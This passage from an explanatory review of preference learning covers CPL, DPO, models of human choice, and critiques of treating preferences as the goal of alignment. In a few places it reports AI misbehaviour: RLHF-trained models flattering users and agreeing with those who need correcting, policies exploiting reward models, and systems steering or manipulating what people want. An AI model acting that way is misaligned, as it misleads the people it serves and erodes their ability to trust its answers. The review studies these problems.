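Here log π(σ) is the log-probability of the action at each step. Training is ordinary supervised learning. Suppose α and γ are both 1 and each segment has two steps. If the policy gives the actions in the first segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, their product is 0.25. If it gives those in the second 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 0.05. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first segment is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05), or 83%. If she did prefer it, training raises that predicted chance. The policy satisfies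 the constraint on advantages automatically, because its probabilities always add up to one.

DPO is the case where both segments are a single step long and start from the same situation. With no later steps, the advantage is r(s, a) − V*(s). Both options share V*(s), so it cancels and leaves the difference in reward. Measuring the policy against an original model, as OpenAI did, then gives DPO's formula. The regret and partial-return models make identical predictions in this case, so DPO's success with language models is not evidence for one over the other.

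Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, which simulates a robot arm doing things such as opening a drawer. The data came from policies that succeeded about half the time. Given exact positions and 10,000 comparisons among 20,000 segments, CPL did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks. Given camera images and the same number of comparisons, it roughly matched the main alternative, which fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning on the stored data. Training from images took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 with the alternative, and CPL's networks had less than a quarter as many parameters.

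CPL gained more from another dataset, which had only 2,500 segments but a label for every possible pair. That comes to about 3.1 million comparisons, which is only practical because a program supplied the labels. In all the MetaWorld tests, the program estimated each segment's regret with the help of a policy trained to succeed every time. The labels therefore followed CPL's own assumption that people judge by regret. The researchers argue that such labels should help the alternative too, since advantages make such a good reward function, but the tests could not show how well CPL works when people judge differently.

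For that, they used 100 or 500 human comparisons per dataset, which other researchers had collected for simulated walking and hopping robots. Higher scores are better:

| Method | Walker, medium-expert data | Walker, replay data | Hopper, medium-expert data | Hopper, replay data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 99.9 | 71.6 | 88.6 | 60.2 |
| The same with a transformer reward model | 110.2 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 78.9 |
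| CPL | 109.2 | 48.3 | 109.1 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly the best on one dataset and clearly the worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels caused the bad result, because one person had made them using rules planned in advance. If they are right, CPL can do badly when the person doesn't judge by regret. Because there were so few answers, the researchers also had to train a model to predict which of two segments the person would prefer, and then used it to label more pairs. So although CPL didn't need a reward for each step in this test, it still relied on a learned model of human judgement.

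### DPO or reinforcement learning

The best evidence for DPO in its original paper comes from summaries of Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. When people compared the two methods, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. In a simpler task, writing positive film reviews, DPO achieved higher reward at any given distance from the original model, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

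These results are for models of at most 6 billion parameters and for particular versions of PPO. In the dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to do better than the base model, so they instead compared DPO with choosing the best of 128 replies according to a reward model. DPO did about as well or better with far less computation. The results are good evidence that DPO is easier to get working than PPO, but weaker evidence that it would beat well-tuned PPO.

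Direct methods may over-optimize, meaning that training keeps improving the measured objective while behaviour gets worse. In two-stage RLHF, this happens when the policy learns to produce text that the reward model scores too highly. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implied reward can be wrong in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight decline late in dialogue training and asked whether over-optimization was the cause, but did not settle the question.

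An example from the CPL paper shows how this could happen. Suppose there are three actions, and people compare only the first two and prefer each half the time. A policy that chooses each of these two half the time fits the answers perfectly. So does a policy that chooses each of them 10% of the time and the third action, which nobody has judged, 80% of the time. DPO has the same problem because its loss, including its built-in penalty, depends only on how the two compared options differ. CPL reduces the problem by giving less weight to the rejected segment, which lowers the loss for policies that keep to actions in the data.

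A more direct remedy is to keep asking people to compare the model's current outputs. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tested this by either collecting all their comparisons on the original model's outputs or collecting new ones as training went on. For Reddit summaries, people preferred the model trained with new comparisons 71% of the time, and the model trained without them often wrote inaccurate summaries. For matching a style, new comparisons made no difference, perhaps because that task needs little data.

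This result is sometimes relevant to choosing between DPO and reinforcement learning, but it does not compare them, because both versions in the 2019 experiment used a reward model and PPO. DPO can also learn from new comparisons, as it did in the 2026 experiments by Oh and colleagues. A separate reward model has the advantage that it can score any number of new replies without another human judgement. PPO had this advantage in the Reddit experiment, where it trained on extra prompts that nobody had labelled, but DPO still did better.

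*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues for DPO because it is much simpler to implement and more stable to train. Both are good reasons to use it on a limited budget, but they do not show which method produces the better model when a company can afford to do either well.

### What CPL has led to

Hejna and colleagues hoped CPL would let language models learn from whole conversations instead of single replies, but in 2023 they knew of no dataset of comparisons that would make this possible. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) extend CPL in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, but for robots and vehicles rather than language models. They collect people's judgments of which of two segments does the task better and whether each segment is safe. Their method, PreSa, minimizes CPL's loss while requiring the policy to favour segments that people called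 safe and avoid those they called unsafe.

In a simulated driving test with real human feedback, people judged 85% of PreSa's behaviour safe, compared with 77% for CPL trained on a single overall preference and 63% for a two-stage method that learned separate models of reward and safety. PreSa also did best at completing the task. The test covered only two manoeuvres, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn, with ten trajectories per method across three training runs, so the gap between PreSa and CPL could easily be due to chance. In a larger set of simulated tasks with computer-generated labels, PreSa still broke the safety limit on 3 of the 17 tasks that Gong and colleagues report in detail.

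## Objections to the model of human choice and to preferences as the goal

DPO, CPL, the regret model and most methods for choosing which questions to ask people rely on the noisy-choice formula. If people's mistakes follow some other pattern, these methods will infer the wrong preferences. Even a method that inferred preferences perfectly might serve the wrong goal, if satisfying preferences is not what an AI system should do.

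### Near-duplicate options

Suppose a person can get around an obstacle by one path on the left or by two almost identical paths on the right, all equally good. The Boltzmann-rational model gives each path a probability of one third, so it predicts that the person will go right two-thirds of the time. With 99 paths on the right, the prediction rises to 99%. But someone who sees only a choice between left and right would go right about half the time.

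This is the normal case in robotics, because trajectories form a continuum. Every trajectory has near-duplicates, but a path across open space has many more than a path through a narrow gap between two obstacles.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, a paper from Dragan's group, tested the prediction with an online grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of people went left. Another 37 people saw the same grid with two more good paths on the right. The Boltzmann-rational model predicted that 23% of them would go left, and 41% did. The researchers' own model, LESS, corrects for crowding:

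P(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / D(path)

Here D is the sum of the path's similarities to every available path. Three near-identical paths therefore share the weight of one, so LESS again predicted 47.5%. The answers clearly conflict with the Boltzmann-rational prediction and are compatible with LESS, but 37 people are too few to rule out a real difference between 41% and 47.5%.

A robot that ignores how many alternatives resemble a demonstration learns too little from it when there are many and too much when there are few. Bobu and colleagues tested LESS, a model that accounts for this similarity, by having 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. LESS drew more consistent conclusions from single demonstrations than the model that ignores similarity when the program considered at most 100 alternative trajectories. It was less consistent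 when the program pooled all 12 people's demonstrations. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the test could not show which model was more accurate.

Comparisons mostly avoid the problem, since a person choosing between two trajectories has only two options. But it returns when a company pools many people's comparisons of text. The standard fit ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers in the dataset, if people compare every pair equally often. Suppose people disagree about four answers in this way:

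| Answer | Wins against the other of A and B | Wins against C | Wins against D | Average | Average with a near-copy of C added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 30% | 57% | 65% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 60% |

The near-copy moves A above B, although nobody has changed their mind about either. If everyone shared one reward function and followed the Bradley-Terry model, the copy would not affect the ranking. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose a remedy that, much like LESS, gives less weight to answers that resemble others. They prove that this weighting limits the effect of near-copies. In a small test with language models as judges, near-copies changed the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one.

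### Choices under risk

Sadigh's lab studied a different failure in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), in which people built a tower of cups with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. The noisy-choice model therefore predicts that people will lean towards the unstable tower, and no amount of assumed noise makes it predict that most will choose the stable one. But most of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower.

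The lab turned to cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both rewards and probabilities before they choose:

v(R) = R^α for gains, and −λ(−R)^β for losses

When α is below 1, each extra point matters less than the one before, and when λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains of the same size. A second formula overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. For example, if α is 0.5 and the probabilities are left unchanged, the sure 20 points are valued at 4.5 and the gamble at 2.0. Applied to these distorted values, the noisy-choice formula predicts that people will choose the stable tower.

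Ten people then built towers with a real robot. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials, and a robot using the noisy-choice model often reached for the same cup they wanted. They finished sooner with the risk-aware robot, whose arm also travelled a shorter distance.

In a driving study, 30 people approached a yellow light in an imaginary rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. Most people stopped even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating had the higher expected reward. The risk-aware model predicted this much better than the other model did. At a 95% chance, when stopping had the higher expected reward, the two models did equally well. When the researchers made one option far better than the other, people chose it 93% of the time. So the risk-aware model seems to matter mainly when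 the options are close in expected reward. It also has more parameters to fit, which could be a problem for a robot that has seen only a few choices.

Kwon and colleagues call the cautious choices suboptimal, but a driver who pays a small fine to avoid any chance of a large one may simply dislike risk. A robot that only has to predict which cup a person will reach for can ignore whether her caution is a mistake or a preference, but a robot learning to act for her has to decide whether to copy that caution or correct it. The researchers could say what counted as a mistake in these studies because they had set the rewards themselves. In reward learning, the rewards have to be inferred from the person's choices, so nobody can say which choices are mistakes.

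### Telling preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this into a general argument. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns her reward into behaviour, biases included. An observer sees only the behaviour, and very different pairs produce the same behaviour:

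- She wants roughly what she seems to want, and pursues it with ordinary human biases.
- She wants the exact opposite, and always acts against her own interests.
- She wants nothing, and just behaves as she does.
- She wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, and performs them perfectly.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because all four explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, favours the wrong ones. The last two need little more than a description of what she does, and the second is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses the signs of the reward and the planner. So a program needs an assumption about what counts as a mistake, which it cannot get from her behaviour. Asking her for comparisons doesn't avoid the problem, because her answers are also behaviour.

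The noisy-choice model already makes such an assumption. Its b cannot be negative, which rules out anyone who reliably picks the worse option. Few people would object to that. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest the richer assumption that people use limited time and memory sensibly, so their errors should be the kind that shortcuts produce. A hurried choice would then be weaker evidence of what someone prefers than a considered one.

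How accurate does the assumption have to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give two answers. In the worst case, a human model can be as close as you like to the truth and still lead to a reward that is badly wrong. Their proof uses a person who is biased at exactly the actions in the dataset and nowhere else, which is unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, the error has a limit:

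average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

The model error is the average divergence between the predicted and the real choices. The constant c is larger when choices respond more sharply to the reward. Roughly, the condition is that once an option starts to lose appeal as the reward changes, it does not regain appeal as the reward changes further in the same direction. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

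This pattern held for simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control. It also held for ten real people, recruited from the researchers' own lab and the wider Berkeley group, who tried to land a simulated spacecraft. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers moved their model from near-perfect piloting towards how these people flew, the estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily.

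This result is encouraging for efforts to improve human models, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct human model would identify a single reward function, and they measure error against a known true reward. They also studied demonstrations, not comparisons. A small error in the reward can still cause bad behaviour in a new environment that magnifies it.

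### The case for keeping one formula

The best defence of the Boltzmann-rational model is that it can combine many kinds of feedback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice. The robot lists what the person could have done, translates each option into a trajectory, and applies the Boltzmann model. If she switches the robot off, her options were to press the button, which corresponds to the robot stopping where it was, or to leave it alone, which corresponds to the robot carrying on. The robot learns that she preferred stopping, and can use this to update the same reward estimate as it would after a comparison, a demonstration or a push on its arm.

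Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula from the weak assumption that a person's choices come, on average, within some distance of the best possible reward. Among the probability distributions that fit this assumption, the Boltzmann-rational one has the highest entropy, so it adds the least extra information. This is a good reason to start with the formula when researchers know nothing else about a person's mistakes, but the cup and path experiments show that they sometimes do know more.

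The robot can also be wrong about which options a person had. If she didn't press a button because she couldn't reach it, the robot will take her inaction for approval. A better formula for human choice would not fix this error, though it could probably replace the current formula without changing the rest of the framework.

### A critical survey by the field's own researchers

Bıyık also co-wrote the survey of RLHF's problems with Sadigh, Dragan and others, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). In it, Casper, Davies and colleagues call a problem tractable if better RLHF could solve it and fundamental if solving it would take some other method. Two of the problems they call fundamental are representing one person's values with a reward function and representing a whole society's values with a single one. Their evidence includes Bıyık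 and Sadigh's 2018 work, which found distinct clusters of people.

In one of their examples, people choose between option A, which is worth 1, and option B, which is worth 10. They always see A's value, but they notice B's only 40% of the time and otherwise think B is worth 0. They therefore choose A in 60% of comparisons, even though their own ratings of B average 4. The comparisons don't reveal B's higher average because they record only which option won, not by how much.

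Later work supports the concern about disagreement. Procaccia and colleagues proved that with two people and two answers, no method can reliably recover the average reward, even from unlimited comparisons. Suppose that together they choose A 45% of the time. Both might give B a reward 0.2 higher than A's, or one might favor A by 2.2 and the other favor B by 100. The pooled data look the same, but B's average lead is 0.2 in the first case and about 49 in the second. Comparing more answers, or recording who gave which answer, can help. The mixture of reward functions in Sadigh's grant abstract was aimed at this problem.

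Casper and colleagues also warned that people can be misled, so training a model for their approval rewards it for seeming right. They noted that models trained with RLHF flatter users' opinions, but said it was unclear how much RLHF caused this. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) consider the case stronger now, citing a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues as evidence that models trained for approval learn to agree with users who need correcting.

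The evidence is more mixed on the survey's warning that active learning depends on unreliable estimates of uncertainty. The warning fits Oh and colleagues' finding that active selection rarely beat random selection, but not the savings that Melikidze and colleagues achieved.

### Preferences as the goal

The problem of flattery would remain even with a perfect model of choice, since some people really do prefer it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2023 survey, reject what they call the preferentist approach. They break it into four theses:

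1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, and a reward or utility function can represent these preferences.
2. Being rational means maximizing expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
3. Aligning a system with one person means satisfying her preferences.
4. Aligning a system with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

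They name DPO and CPL among the methods that assume the first. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, offer some evidence that the approach is common. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and used preferences instead. But they searched for work that cited four influential papers, including those by Christiano and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues, so they were bound to find a lot of preference learning.

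Against the first thesis, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people can't always rank their options. Someone might have to choose between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom. She may think neither is better without thinking them equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary in one would settle the choice. The noisy-choice formula can only treat her indecision as a tie. Christiano and colleagues let people decline to compare two clips, but that leaves the hard cases out of the data.

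The objection to the second thesis is that an assistant maximizing its total reward over many conversations has an incentive to steer people towards requests that are easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant preferences about how to do each task but none about which task it gets. They concede that nobody yet knows how to build such an assistant at scale, and that a system uncertain about its reward, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, might also be safe.

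One objection to the third thesis is that people's preferences change. A defender can reply that a system should satisfy informed preferences, meaning what someone would want if she knew more and thought for longer. This reply addresses mistakes and ignorance, but it helps less when she takes up a new way of life and comes to value different things, because neither her earlier nor her later self may be the better informed.

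The fourth thesis is supported by a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It says that if every person and the system obey the axioms of expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the answers that companies collect may not be the preferences the theorem is about. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories, and many of them might also think that it shouldn't.

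Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that suit a system's social role and are negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant, for example, would help someone think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and would refuse to harm others on that person's behalf.

### How much of the work this affects

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to most of the lab's robotics work. For example, when someone weighs a robot arm's speed against its distance from a laptop, a single number can reasonably summarize what she wants.

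Relying on the passenger's preferences alone is harder to justify in driving. A passenger can decide how briskly a car accelerates on an empty road, but the car's distance from other cars also matters to the people in them. The 2017 method learned the weight on that distance from the passenger's answers alone. If standards should fit a system's social role, the rules of the road should set at least a minimum standard for the car. The model of human choice can also be wrong even when the task is narrow, as it was with the cup-stacking robot.

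Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to only part of language-model RLHF. The people who compare replies usually judge whether they are helpful, truthful or harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that this already teaches a model the standards of an assistant, even if developers describe it as satisfying preferences. They doubt that the resulting reward represents what a user wants across different situations or over several years. They also object to developers pooling contested judgements as if they were votes. A company that adopted their view but kept the Bradley-Terry model would still have that model's problems with near-identical options and disagreement among raters.

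Kazeev and Phan agree that preferences are the wrong target, but they don't trust negotiation either. They argue that it may endorse harmful values if some of the parties hold them. They would train AI to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and leave room for differing values within those limits. For example, a model could draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a testimonial for it. The evidence on flattery supports checking facts against something other than approval. But Kazeev and Phan's definition of competence still depends on preferences, because they let the user's goal decide whether advice about education should aim at earnings, independence or civic life.

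*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) also proposes relying less on what people choose and more on axioms of rational preference that most people accept. One such axiom rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For groups, the paper discusses keeping only the rankings that everyone shares. This respects disagreement, but a single dissenter can remove a ranking, so few may remain to guide a system on contested questions.

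All of these proposals have to deal with AI's influence on what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on decades of psychology to argue that people partly form their preferences while acting and answering questions. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate. A robot that picks its own questions could have a similar effect, for instance by always showing a fast trajectory next to a reckless one.

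Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should govern how a system changes people's preferences over time, so that the changes are free of manipulation and people endorse them on reflection. Their case rests mostly on research about people in general, and they don't settle the hardest part, which is deciding what influence to allow. A ban on all influence would forbid even the kind a good teacher has, but a rule that allowed any influence people later endorse would also allow a system to shape that endorsement.
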